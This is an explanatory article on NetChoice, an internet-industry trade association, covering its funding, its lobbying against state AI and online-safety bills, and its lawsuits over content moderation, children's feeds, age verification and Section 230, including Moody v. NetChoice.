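# NetChoice: its lawsuits and lobbying on state online-safety and AI laws

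## What NetChoice is and how it works

NetChoice is a trade association in Washington, D.C. Its members are internet companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, which fund it to advance their shared interests. It lobbies Congress and state legislatures, and it often sues when a state passes a law its members dislike. Most of its suits concern social media, particularly how platforms moderate posts and build feeds, and whether they must check users' ages.

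Since 2024, NetChoice has also opposed state bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and has pressed for a federal law to override them. In July 2026, NetChoice (2026) told the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, that non-binding guidance could not replace such a law, and asked the agency to advise Congress on a national statute.

### From e-commerce lobby to litigant

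NetChoice launched on June 27, 2001. Its founders were the auction site eBay, the travel site Orbitz and a dozen smaller companies and associations. *E-Commerce Lobby Formed* (Cox, 2001) reports that they originally wanted to defend online sellers against protectionist laws, which older businesses might use to keep internet rivals out. One example on the group's website was that traditional moving companies resented online firms that let customers pack their own goods. A spokesman conceded that there was "no particular bogeyman". One Democrat and one Republican in Congress endorsed the launch, and the group did not yet have an executive director.

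For most of the next two decades NetChoice worked on commerce. The timeline in NetChoice's *About Us* includes a Supreme Court brief against Michigan's ban on wine shipments from other states, a television segment about barriers to online estate agents, and lawsuits against six states over sales tax. It also includes an early suit against Maine over a law on minors' use of online services. NetChoice says it won an injunction, and Maine repealed the law in 2010. The Maine case looks unusual for its time but resembles much of the group's current work. NetChoice turned to social media in 2021, when it sued Florida and Texas over laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts.

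Steve DelBianco, the president and chief executive, has led NetChoice for most of its history. He has testified at 25 congressional hearings and more than 100 state hearings, according to his NetChoice staff profile. Carl Szabo, the former vice president and general counsel, was for years the group's most visible spokesman. He left in September 2024, and NetChoice credited him with helping it grow from a team of two. Bartlett Cleland is now general counsel, and Amy Bos, the vice president of government affairs, runs the group's lobbying.

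NetChoice's litigation is largely the work of Chris Marchese, who joined in 2019 from the litigation arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby. He founded NetChoice's Litigation Center, which Paul Taske directs. In 2026 NetChoice promoted Marchese to vice president of litigation and legal strategy. It is unclear whether he still holds that position. NetChoice's August 2026 staff list omits him, but his profile on the same site still listed the new title late that month.

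### Members and money

NetChoice's membership changes over time. In a May 2026 complaint against Nebraska, NetChoice (2026) said its members included YouTube (which Google owns), Meta, TikTok, Reddit and Snap. Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Files First Case Over Chicago's Social Media Tax* (2026) names Meta, Google and Amazon as members. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *NetChoice keeps suing, states keep legislating in age check tug-of-war* listed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, among the companies for which NetChoice fights age-check laws.

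NetChoice's members do not always agree with it, so its filings do not necessarily reflect each company's view. OpenAI, for example, has endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that NetChoice opposes. *Blackburn, Blumenthal Announce OpenAI Endorsement of Kids Online Safety Act*, from Senator Blackburn's office, quotes OpenAI's head of global affairs calling the bill "a big and important step". OpenAI also disagreed with NetChoice on Illinois SB 315, a 2026 bill on frontier AI.

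NetChoice is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the federal tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. It pays no federal income tax on its dues, but donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. ProPublica's *Netchoice*, which compiles the group's tax returns, has figures for 2017 to 2023. Impala's *NetChoice*, a nonprofit database profile, has figures for 2024.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) |
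|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 2018 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2019 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 2020 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 2021 | 14.6 | 12.7 |
| 2022 | 34.1 | 31.6 |
| 2023 | 15.3 | 13.2 |
| 2024 | 22.6 | 21.5 |

NetChoice's revenue grew almost elevenfold between 2020 and 2022, and since 2020 nearly all of it has come from contributions. Business leagues do not have to name their contributors publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how much Meta or Google pays. The growth almost certainly had causes beyond the Florida and Texas lawsuits, which began in 2021. Congress was considering antitrust bills aimed at the largest platforms at the time, and NetChoice lobbied on those too. Salaries made up about $2 million of the $31.6 million NetChoice spent in 2022.

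### How it lobbies and sues

NetChoice usually gets involved well before a bill becomes law. It publishes yearly watchlists of state bills, sends staff to testify, and writes to the governor if a bill passes. In May 2026, for example, NetChoice (2026) testified that Illinois SB 315 would require AI developers to undergo outside audits for which no recognised standards or certified auditors existed, with penalties of up to $3 million. In June it made much the same argument in a letter asking Governor Pritzker to veto the bill.

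If the governor signs a bill, NetChoice may sue. Szabo testified against Florida's content moderation bill and a Utah bill on minors' accounts, and NetChoice later challenged both in court. Such testimony also serves the litigation, because it warns legislators of the constitutional objections NetChoice will raise before a judge.

NetChoice set up its Litigation Center in March 2023, when it already had four federal suits under way. Arkansas Online's *NetChoice launches new litigation center* explained at the time that Congress had passed no comprehensive law on social media and that judges were increasingly making the rules. Marchese argued that "Industry has to have a consistent voice". When he was promoted in 2026, the Center had 25 active cases.

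A trade association can bring these cases because of a doctrine called associational standing. Under a test the Supreme Court set in 1977, an association may sue for its members if at least one of them could have sued on its own, if the case relates to the association's purpose, and if neither the claim nor the remedy requires the members to take part individually. NetChoice easily meets the second condition because it exists to oppose burdens on internet companies. The third is harder to meet because a court may want to know how a law would affect each service.

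The arrangement lets companies share the costs of a suit against a child-safety law without putting their own names on it. Critics object that the companies stay unnamed. *The Two Faces of Big Tech*, by Accountable Tech, an advocacy group that campaigns against the large platforms, contrasts TikTok's public promises to keep out children under 13 with the suit it was helping to fund against an Ohio age-verification law. The charge of hypocrisy is only partly fair, because a company can want to keep young children off its service and still think that a particular statute violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. But the arrangement does make it harder for the public to see who is paying for the suit.

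### Friends of the court

NetChoice also files amicus briefs, in which someone who is not a party to a case tries to inform or persuade the court. It has filed briefs supporting the AI company Anthropic in a suit brought by the music publisher Concord, and Meta in a Supreme Court case against Vermont.

Other groups file such briefs in support of NetChoice, and some of them have received money from it. The Intercept's *The Gaping Hole in Supreme Court Rules for Tracking Links Between Litigants* (2024) reported that NetChoice gave more than $800,000 to organisations that later supported it in the Florida and Texas cases. In 2022 the think tank TechFreedom received $450,000 and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, received $150,000. Smaller sums went to the Goldwater Institute, the Pelican Institute and the National Taxpayers Union.

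None of these groups appears to have broken a rule. The Supreme Court requires filers to disclose only money meant to pay for the brief, and NetChoice had labelled its two largest gifts "general operations". Its spokeswoman, Krista Chavez, told The Intercept, "We only give groups general support with no strings attached." TechFreedom's counsel said that "nobody may purchase our opinions or legal positions". Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, has proposed a wider rule that would make filers name anyone who gave them more than $100,000, or more than 3 percent of their revenue, in the past year.

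The recipients are mostly free-market organisations that might well have backed NetChoice without a grant, and they were a small share of the 127 signatories that NetChoice counted across 44 supporting briefs. NetChoice has also had support from outside the free-market movement, including from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, in its 2023 challenge to an Arkansas age-verification law. Still, a judge who read TechFreedom's brief as the view of an outsider would have lacked a relevant fact. The two organisations have since drawn closer. Corbin Barthold, who in 2024 signed a brief for NetChoice in a Mississippi case as counsel for TechFreedom, joined the Litigation Center in 2026. NetChoice said that he would work on AI as well as online speech.

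NetChoice has given grants to some groups whose names don't suggest a link to the technology industry. *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*, by Issue One, a nonprofit that favours tighter rules for platforms, found that NetChoice supplied all of the $210,000 that the Stop Child Predators Coalition raised in 2023. That December, Stop Child Predators, apparently the same organisation or a close relative, signed a Supreme Court brief supporting NetChoice, led by Chamber of Progress (2023). Issue One also found that NetChoice gave $580,000 in 2024 to Patriot Voices, more than three quarters of what the group raised that year. Patriot Voices was founded by the former Republican senator Rick Santorum and campaigned against the Kids Online Safety Act.

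### Political and industry ties

NetChoice leans right. DelBianco sits on the Private Enterprise Board of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and mostly conservative state legislators draft model bills together. Chris Cox, a member of NetChoice's board, is a former Republican congressman. In 2025 the group signed President Trump's pledge on AI education.

TikTok's case suggests that politicians can also influence the association. TikTok joined in 2019, and NetChoice defended it against state attempts to ban the app. In May 2024 TikTok dropped off the membership list. Two people told Politico that the office of Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader in the House, had pressed NetChoice to remove the company. By May 2026 NetChoice was again naming TikTok as a member in court.

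Despite these ties, NetChoice has sued Florida, Texas, Arkansas and several other states with Republican governments. When Arkansas appealed one of its losses, 33 other states and the District of Columbia filed a brief supporting it. According to Biometric Update's *Coalition of states hammers NetChoice in defense of Arkansas Social Media Safety Act*, they accused the platforms of enlisting NetChoice "to fight all efforts to regulate their business practices".

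NetChoice's closest partner in court is the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an older trade group that sued alongside it in Florida and Texas. Meta and Google belong to both, while Apple belongs only to CCIA, according to Biometric Update's *Online safety laws in US face powerful pushback from Big Tech's legal avatars* (2025). TechNet, another industry lobby, joined NetChoice in January 2025 to challenge a federal rule on the supervision of payment apps. Chamber of Progress presents itself as centre-left but draws on many of the same companies. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) lists Google, Amazon, Apple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the group's members. A large company can reach legislators of either party through these associations.

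### Taxes and other commercial disputes

NetChoice continues its older commercial work. In 2021 NetChoice, CCIA and the US Chamber of Commerce sued Maryland over a new tax on digital advertising revenue, which came with a ban on telling customers that the tax was the reason for a higher price. A federal appeals court held in August 2025 that the ban violated the First Amendment, and the trial court struck it down in October, according to NetChoice's review of that year's cases (NetChoice, 2025). In 2026 Maryland's Tax Court struck down the tax itself. NetChoice's *Litigation Center* also reports two suits against Illinois in 2026, one over a tax on social media users and one over a digital advertising tax. ProPublica's *Lobbying by NetChoice* shows that the group lobbied on the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, an antitrust bill that would have limited how the largest platforms could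 favour their own products, and on privacy bills as far back as the Do-Not-Track Online Act of 2011. In July 2025 NetChoice credited Trump when the European Union dropped its plans for a digital tax on American companies.

### The legal ideas behind the cases

A plaintiff bringing a facial challenge asks a court to strike down a law in all its uses, while one bringing an as-applied challenge asks only that the state not use the law against particular parties or services. If a city required a permit for every public gathering, a church could challenge the whole ordinance or only its application to the church's own picnic. NetChoice (2025) brought both kinds of challenge in its complaint against Georgia. The difference matters because in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent the Florida and Texas cases back for a fuller analysis of the facial challenges, as Masnick explains in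 *netchoice v. paxton*.

A preliminary injunction blocks a law while the case continues. It is based on the judge's prediction of the outcome and does not settle the case. In 2025, a judge blocked Georgia's age-check law this way before any final ruling. A permanent injunction comes after the trial court's final judgment, but despite the name, an appeals court can still reverse it. For example, a judge struck down Ohio's parental-consent law in April 2025, and the appeals court ruled against NetChoice in June 2026.

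Courts apply stricter or milder tests to laws that restrict speech. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test, a law must be the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. This test normally applies when a law singles out speech for its content, and Arkansas's age-verification law failed it in March 2025. Under intermediate scrutiny, a milder test, a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A limit on the volume of loudspeakers at night, whatever the speaker is saying, would usually pass. Lawyers on both sides spend much of their effort arguing over which test applies, because that often decides the case.

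On November 13, 2026, NetChoice sued New York over a law that requires social media platforms to display mental health warnings. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), the group's announcement, says the state is forcing websites to act as its "mouthpieces". This is an objection to compelled speech, which is speech that the government requires a person or company to make. A state would answer that it has long required warnings on dangerous products.

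Section 230 is the 1996 federal provision that bars treating online services as the publisher of what their users post. If a user libels a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Meta. The provision's limits are less clear. In a dispute over casino-style games, a trial judge held that Section 230 protected Meta for hosting and promoting the apps but not for helping players buy virtual chips. Meta (2026) has appealed the ruling.

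Preemption means that federal law overrides state or city law. Chicago charges social media companies 50 cents a month for each local user above 100,000. NetChoice argues that the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that restricts taxes on online business, preempts the charge. A preemption argument requires a federal law, and NetChoice is still asking Congress to pass one for AI.

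## Lawsuits over content moderation, feeds and design, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, NetChoice and CCIA challenged the Florida and Texas laws on content moderation. The U.S. Supreme Court decided both cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). NetChoice won most of the free-speech argument, but the Court also made clear how hard it is to strike down a whole law at once. Judges have since applied the same test to laws on children's feeds and product design, with mixed results for NetChoice.

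### What Florida and Texas required

Florida's SB 7072 applied to platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or more than 100 million monthly users. It set fines of up to $250,000 a day for banning political candidates, according to ITPro's *Judge blocks Florida's social media law*. Platforms also could not demote posts by or about candidates, or act against a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it published. The digital-rights group EFF pointed out that this category included popular YouTube and Twitch streamers. Platforms had to apply their standards consistently and could change them only once every 30 days. If they removed or altered a post, they had to give the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days. The law exempted companies that owned a theme park in Florida, such as Disney, until the legislature dropped the exemption in 2022.

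Texas's HB 20 applied to social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly users. It prohibited them from "censoring" users or posts because of their viewpoint, and censoring included demoting and demonetising posts as well as removing them. A platform could still exclude a whole subject. Texas's solicitor general told the Supreme Court that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but not just the posts that supported it. Platforms also had to explain each removal and answer appeals within 14 days.

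Politicians in both states said they wanted to stop platforms from silencing conservatives. Judge Robert Hinkle blocked most of Florida's law on June 30, 2021, the day before its start date. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas law that December.

On May 11, 2022, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, lifted the Texas injunction without an opinion, according to NetChoice's timeline. NetChoice and CCIA asked the Supreme Court to restore it, and the Court did so on May 31 by a vote of 5-4. The majority gave no reasons. Justice Elena Kagan voted against restoring the injunction, although two years later she wrote the opinion in *Moody*.

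By then the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, had upheld most of the injunction against SB 7072. In September 2022 the Fifth Circuit ruled for Texas, this time with a full opinion, but it agreed to keep HB 20 on hold while NetChoice appealed. The two appeals courts disagreed about whether moderation was speech, and the Supreme Court took both cases.

### Editors or carriers

NetChoice argued that a platform is a kind of editor. Facebook and YouTube receive far more posts than any user could read, so they write rules about what to remove, demote or label, and build algorithms to apply them. The feed reflects the company's views about what is worth showing. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court held that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to its criticism, because choosing what to print is part of the newspaper's speech. If a feed resembles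 an opinion page, a state that forces a platform to keep unwanted posts is changing the platform's speech and must justify doing so under the First Amendment.

The Eleventh Circuit mostly agreed. It saw no legitimate interest in countering private "censorship" by tilting public debate, and thought that requiring platforms to explain millions of decisions a day would burden them too heavily. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Summary Judgment* (2026) lists twelve contested items in SB 7072, nine of which the Eleventh Circuit had considered likely unconstitutional. The other three required platforms to publish their standards, give notice of changes and disclose view counts.

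Texas argued that platforms are more like telephone companies because they carry billions of other people's messages and screen out only a small share. Few readers take a stranger's post as Facebook's own opinion, the state said, so requiring Facebook to carry the post does not make Facebook say anything. The Supreme Court had accepted similar reasoning when it let California require a shopping mall to admit people handing out leaflets and let Congress require law schools to admit military recruiters. In their amended complaint, NetChoice and CCIA (2025) quote the state's position that platforms "act as common carriers", which the government may compel to publish objectionable speech.

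The Fifth Circuit accepted most of this. It compared platforms to "indispensable conduits for transporting information", according to Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton*, a summary of the litigation. It held that moderation was not speech and that, even if it were, Texas could regulate it to protect a diversity of ideas. The court also saw little burden in requiring platforms to explain removals, since they already ran a complaints process and would only have to expand it.

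The comparison between platforms and common carriers is weakest for a platform's main feed. A telephone company doesn't rank its customers' calls or attach warning labels to them, as Facebook does with posts. But a service that delivers private messages is much more like a telephone company, and this difference mattered at the Supreme Court.

### What *Moody* decided

All nine justices voted to vacate both appeals rulings. Kagan wrote the majority opinion, which four justices joined in full and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined in part.

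On the main feeds, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with NetChoice. Kagan wrote that selecting and arranging other people's speech is expressive, whether on an opinion page or in Facebook's News Feed. Platforms keep their First Amendment protection even if they accept most posts. In an earlier case, the Court had let the organisers of a Boston parade exclude a gay and lesbian group whose message they rejected, although they had admitted almost everyone else. But under HB 20, Facebook could not demote posts for supporting Nazi ideology or encouraging teenage suicide.

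Texas had defended the law as a way to balance the mix of views online. The Court held that this aim would fail even intermediate scrutiny, because the government may not alter private speech to suit its own idea of balance. Kagan noted that states could still regulate platforms, for example by enforcing competition law, and that many other interests might justify rules for social media.

The Court nevertheless sent both cases back because NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which seek to strike down a whole law. Under the First Amendment, such a challenge succeeds only if the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. To decide that, a court must work out which companies and services the law covers and which of its uses violate the First Amendment, then weigh those uses against the rest. Neither appeals court had done this, because the parties had argued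 almost entirely about Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

Kagan illustrated the problem by comparing News Feed with Facebook's direct messages. If Facebook wants to remove a post discouraging vaccination from News Feed and HB 20 makes it keep the post, Texas is altering a collection that Facebook has edited, which is probably unconstitutional. If a user sends the same text to a friend in a private message, Facebook probably isn't expressing anything by delivering it, so Texas may be free to forbid Facebook from blocking it.

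A court would then have to ask similar questions about other services the law might cover, such as customer reviews on Etsy or payments between friends on Venmo. If HB 20 mainly regulates feeds, a court could strike it down despite a few lawful applications elsewhere. The facial challenge fails if the law mostly affects services that involve no expression, although Facebook could still win an as-applied challenge over News Feed.

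The Court did not say how to weigh one set of uses against the other. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined Kagan's opinion in full, wrote separately that a facial challenge covering so many different services might be a "daunting, if not impossible, task". She advised NetChoice's members to challenge the laws as applied to particular feeds instead.

Three justices would not have gone as far as Kagan on speech. Justice Samuel Alito called much of her opinion "nonbinding dicta", meaning remarks that lower courts need not follow (Hudson, 2024, *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*). Justice Clarence Thomas favoured reconsidering the common-carrier argument.

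### Feeds without editors, and moderation by AI

In a footnote, Kagan wrote that the opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' online behavior and apply no content standards. Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds were different because both companies also removed or demoted posts under their own rules.

Barrett gave examples of where the line might fall. If people at a company decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that choice, even if the algorithm does nearly all of the deleting. An algorithm that simply shows users what they will probably like might be different. She also asked what would happen if a company told an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and left a large language model to decide what counted as hateful. In that case, it is not obvious that a human has chosen to reject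 a particular view.

A company could reply that it chose the tool, wrote the instruction and can overrule the results. That argument seems reasonable when staff have tested the model and know roughly what it will remove. It is weaker if nobody at the company could predict what the model would do. Barrett did not settle the point, but her vote matters. She was one of the five justices who joined the majority in full, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

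Critics of the platforms read the decision narrowly. Tom McBrien, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that often files briefs against NetChoice, argued in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (2024) that the Court had signalled protection only for curation that enforces a platform's content rules. On this reading, much of what determines the order of a feed could fall outside the First Amendment. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* called it unclear what would happen to an algorithm that mostly follows user preferences but also does a little moderation.

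### Florida goes to trial and Texas starts again

Judge Hinkle of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida answered part of that question in June 2026. By then NetChoice and CCIA had amended their Florida complaint to add what they called an as-applied claim, and both sides had asked for judgment without a trial. Florida's whole defence was that the First Amendment did not apply, because algorithms chose posts to keep users engaged. Hinkle rejected this, reasoning that people write the standards and build algorithms that follow them, so the First Amendment covers feeds that mix editorial judgment with automated ranking.

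But he thought the technology could still affect how much regulation the First Amendment allows. If a platform mainly shows people whatever will keep them engaged, a state might be able to impose rules on it that would be unconstitutional on other platforms. This makes the ruling a smaller victory for NetChoice than it appears.

Hinkle also refused to give NetChoice judgment. He found SB 7072 unconstitutional in many of its uses, but said NetChoice had not yet proved that those uses outweighed the lawful ones. He required the same kind of proof for the new claim, which he treated as "quasi-facial" because it covered every member's website that curated other people's posts. A trade association that wants to protect all its members at once may therefore struggle to use the narrower challenge that Barrett recommended.

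NetChoice had a stronger argument that two provisions were too vague. One barred platforms from placing candidates' posts in a more or less prominent position than others. Hinkle observed that compliance was impossible, since every post in a feed must appear above or below another. The other required consistent moderation, which he thought invited arbitrary enforcement. He said that a single platform suing only over vagueness might well have won immediately, but he preferred to try all the issues together.

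Paul Taske said in NetChoice's *Another Blow to Florida's SB 7072* that Florida's central argument had failed. Atkins (2026) reported in *Free Speech Fight Over Fla. Social Media Law Goes To Trial* that Hinkle sent the case to a bench trial, which a judge decides without a jury. Washington County News' *Tech law fight continues into 2026* gave the start date as September 8, 2026.

The Texas case has moved more slowly. After *Moody*, Judge Andrew Oldham wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *NetChoice, L.L.C. v. Paxton* (2024) that the trial court must establish which companies and services HB 20 covers and how each one moderates posts. Two feeds on the same platform might need separate analysis, since X, for example, might use different algorithms for its "For You" and "Following" feeds. The trial court must also measure how much the duty to explain removals would burden each service.

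NetChoice had argued that the law's "heartland applications", its effects on the main social media feeds, were enough to decide the case. Oldham called that the same error the Supreme Court had identified. He also blamed NetChoice for the lack of evidence, because it had opposed discovery, in which each side obtains information from the other. The trial court had given Texas only 30 days for discovery.

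To prove that their feeds are expressive, platforms may have to show an opposing state how their algorithms work, which companies usually keep secret. Calvert (2024), in *Rebuked by the Supreme Court, Fifth Circuit Now Is Making Life Rough*, warned that platforms might face a longer and harder fight despite their win at the Supreme Court.

NetChoice and CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) challenges HB 20's ban on viewpoint discrimination, several of its disclosure rules, and part of a newer Texas law, HB 3133. When they filed it in August 2025, CCIA (2025) said enforcement of HB 20 remained on hold. The case was still under way at the end of November, according to Clearinghouse.

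### Design codes and children's feeds

States have increasingly shifted from regulating content moderation to regulating how companies design services for minors. Design laws do not order a platform to carry any particular post, so challengers have a harder time showing that the laws interfere with editorial choice.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, passed in 2022, regulates default settings, data use and manipulative design features in online services that children are likely to use. NetChoice won an early injunction against the whole law. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit appeals court kept the block on a requirement that companies assess and reduce the risk of exposing children to harmful material. It sent the rest back to the trial court for the analysis that *Moody* required, and the trial judge blocked the law again in 2025.

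The Ninth Circuit reversed much of that second injunction on March 12, 2026 (EPIC, *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity*, 2026). The court found that NetChoice had not shown that the law's definition of covered services was unconstitutional on its face, and had offered no evidence that estimating users' ages would keep anyone from seeing content. But it kept the block on rules about children's data and "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate users) because terms such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being were too vague. California could fix the vagueness by rewriting those terms.

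California's SB 976, passed in 2024, restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents. NetChoice challenged it, and in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit left most of the law in place. It held that NetChoice lacked associational standing for an as-applied challenge to the feed rules, because each company's algorithm would need separate evidence. The court blocked a rule that hid "like" counts from minors by default, because the rule singled out a particular kind of information and the court thought it would probably fail strict scrutiny.

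Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases against SB 976. A federal trial judge ruled against them on August 6, 2026 (EPIC, 2026). The companies argued that they use a personalised feed to tell users "We think you will be interested in this content". The judge called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". EPIC had filed a brief supporting California, and the judge cited it several times.

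That ruling can be consistent with Hinkle's. Florida tried to control how platforms treated particular speakers and viewpoints, while California is regulating the use of personal data to keep minors engaged. But a single algorithm may both use a teenager's viewing history and demote posts that break the platform's rules. If a court can't separate the two functions, restricting one may also restrict the other.

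Three other states have tried related approaches:

- **Maryland:** NetChoice sued in February 2025 over the Maryland Kids Code, which asks companies to consider the "best interests of children" when they design products. The Ninth Circuit's vagueness ruling gives NetChoice a useful argument because California's law used similar language, but it does not bind federal judges in Maryland.
- **Arkansas:** In June 2025 NetChoice challenged a law against algorithms and features that a platform knows, or should know, would cause a user to develop an eating disorder, buy illegal drugs, become addicted to the platform or attempt suicide. The link to serious harm gives Arkansas a strong interest. But a platform can't easily predict whether recommending a song about drugs, for example, would break the law.
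- **New York:** The SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 restricts personalised feeds for minors without parental consent and limits overnight notifications. NetChoice opposed it. The act closely resembles SB 976, so the California rulings are likely to matter to any challenge.

### Does NetChoice bring enough evidence?

EPIC argues that NetChoice has used the First Amendment to seek "broad immunity from regulation" for technology companies. It says NetChoice attacks whole laws based on hypothetical effects, without showing how they would affect actual services. The Ninth Circuit's March 2026 opinion supports part of this criticism. The court said NetChoice had been in enough of these cases that it presumably knew what a facial challenge required.

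NetChoice took a different view in its Texas court filings, arguing that HB 20's main targets were obvious and that the "precise burdens on specific websites are not material" to whether the law is constitutional. It had also told the trial court that the issues were purely legal, so extensive discovery was unnecessary. There is also a practical case for suing early. A platform that had to wait until a state punished it might remove or keep posts just to avoid fines, and users would never know what the law had changed.

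EPIC is right that NetChoice's evidence has often been too weak to justify the remedy it wants, but "immunity" goes too far. NetChoice is asking judges to apply the First Amendment to these laws, and judges have agreed that it applies to Florida's and have blocked specific rules in California. Even sympathetic commentators dislike how *Moody* left these cases. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida's Social Media Law Is "Literally Impossible" To Obey* (2026) complains that the Supreme Court "kinda punted", leaving Florida's law to go to trial five years after Hinkle first blocked it.

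### Section 230 and *Gonzalez v. Google*

NetChoice also uses Section 230 to defend platforms, and in its Florida complaint it argues that the provision preempts SB 7072. The Supreme Court considered the scope of Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google*. Islamic State gunmen had killed Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student, in Paris in 2015. Her family sued Google because YouTube had recommended the group's videos. They argued that Section 230 does not protect such recommendations because they are the company's own conduct.

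NetChoice filed a brief supporting Google in Gonzalez v. Google. Google argued that YouTube has too many videos to show them all and must choose among them, so recommending videos is part of publishing them. It also argued that Section 230 would protect very little of what a modern website does if it did not cover recommendations. In May 2023, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. It had ruled in a companion case against Twitter that similar facts did not amount to aiding terrorism, so the Gonzalez family's claims would probably fail anyway.

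*Moody* has since made NetChoice's position harder to defend. If a feed is the platform's own speech, injured users can argue that it falls outside Section 230, which covers only what other people post. Huddleston (2026) describes a Third Circuit decision that accepted this reasoning and allowed a claim over an algorithm's recommendations. Texas has similarly argued that NetChoice's First Amendment position contradicts its position on Section 230, a question Oldham left for the trial court.

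The two positions are not necessarily inconsistent. A newspaper exercises editorial judgment when it chooses which readers' letters to print, and it can also be liable if a letter is libellous. Congress could exempt websites from that liability without denying that they make editorial choices. But this defence works best for platforms that arrange other people's posts. A chatbot composes its own answers, and Huddleston expects these questions to become more complicated as courts hear claims over what AI programs produce.

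## Lawsuits over age checks, parental consent and warning labels, 2023 to 2026

Some states regulated feeds, while others tried to control which minors could open a social media account. Utah and Arkansas passed early versions of these account laws in 2023, and about a dozen states have since passed laws to protect minors online. At first NetChoice won almost every challenge. In June 2025, a federal judge in Georgia counted at least eight other state laws that NetChoice had challenged and noted that courts had blocked nearly all of them. In 2026, however, NetChoice lost appeals in Ohio and Georgia, largely because it had challenged entire laws without enough evidence about what they covered.

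### How the laws work

Most of these laws require a platform to verify a user's age and, if the user is under 16 or 18, depending on the state, get a parent's permission before opening an account. Some states take a different approach. Florida bars children under 14 from having accounts on certain platforms, and Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day per platform for users under 16, which parents can change.

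Ohio's law applies to children under 16. *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (Clay, Batchelder and Ritz, 2026), which contains the appeals court's three opinions on the law, describes its terms. The law covers websites where users can socialise, build profiles, list their connections and post content, if the site targets children or children can reasonably be expected to visit it. A court may consider eleven factors to decide this, including the site's music, its animated characters and whether it features celebrities who appeal to children. The law exempts sites where users only review products or comment on stories from established news outlets.

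Parents can give consent by signing a form, using a credit card or calling a toll-free number, among other methods. The platform must also tell them what moderation features it offers. Fines are up to $1,000 a day for the first 60 days, $5,000 a day for the next 30 and $10,000 a day after that. A platform that violated the law for 100 days could owe $310,000.

### The case against the laws

NetChoice makes much the same arguments in every state. On its page about the Ohio case, it argues that age checks make everyone, including adults, hand over private records before they can read or post lawful speech. It says companies would then have to store those records, which would attract criminals. It also argues that families, not the state, should decide how their children use the internet.

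Civil-liberties groups share the first objection. The ACLU of Ohio argues in *Netchoice, LLC v. Yost (amicus)* that the law burdens adults because they may have to prove their age to avoid the consent requirement. FIRE, a free-speech group, says in its case summary, *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, that the law requires age checks for all users.

But Ohio reads its law more narrowly. The text doesn't mention age verification, and the state's lawyer told the trial court that it was "a self-reporting statute". On that reading, if a child lied about being over 16, the company would not have to investigate. This weakens the privacy argument in Ohio, although it makes the law easy for children to evade. The privacy argument is much stronger against Georgia's law, which explicitly requires platforms to verify every user's age.

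NetChoice's argument about minors relies on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court held that minors have First Amendment rights, and that a state has no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be ...". It also doubted that a state helps parents by making a child's access to speech depend on their permission, because many parents do not object to the speech. NetChoice uses this reasoning to answer the point that a consent law leaves the decision with parents, since the state still chooses the default and parents who do not object have to act to change it.

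### The states' case

States say they are responding to harm. When Ohio passed its law, Jon Husted, then lieutenant governor, called social media "intentionally addictive", according to ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026). In court, the state relied heavily on the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory, which reported that up to 95 percent of 13- to 17-year-olds used social media.

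In their opinions, Clay and colleagues discuss several of the studies in that advisory. One followed 6,595 American adolescents. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had twice the risk of poor mental health outcomes, after adjusting for their earlier mental health. Another used Facebook's gradual introduction at American colleges as a natural experiment, comparing students before and after it arrived. Depression rose 9 percent over its baseline and anxiety rose 12 percent.

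The college study gives better evidence of cause and effect than a survey, but it involved young adults using an early version of Facebook, so its results may not apply to 14-year-olds using TikTok. The Surgeon General acknowledged that most of the research was correlational and that social media helps some young people find friends and support. Another study in Ohio's evidence reported mixed experimental results. The evidence justifies serious concern, but it doesn't show which legal restriction would help.

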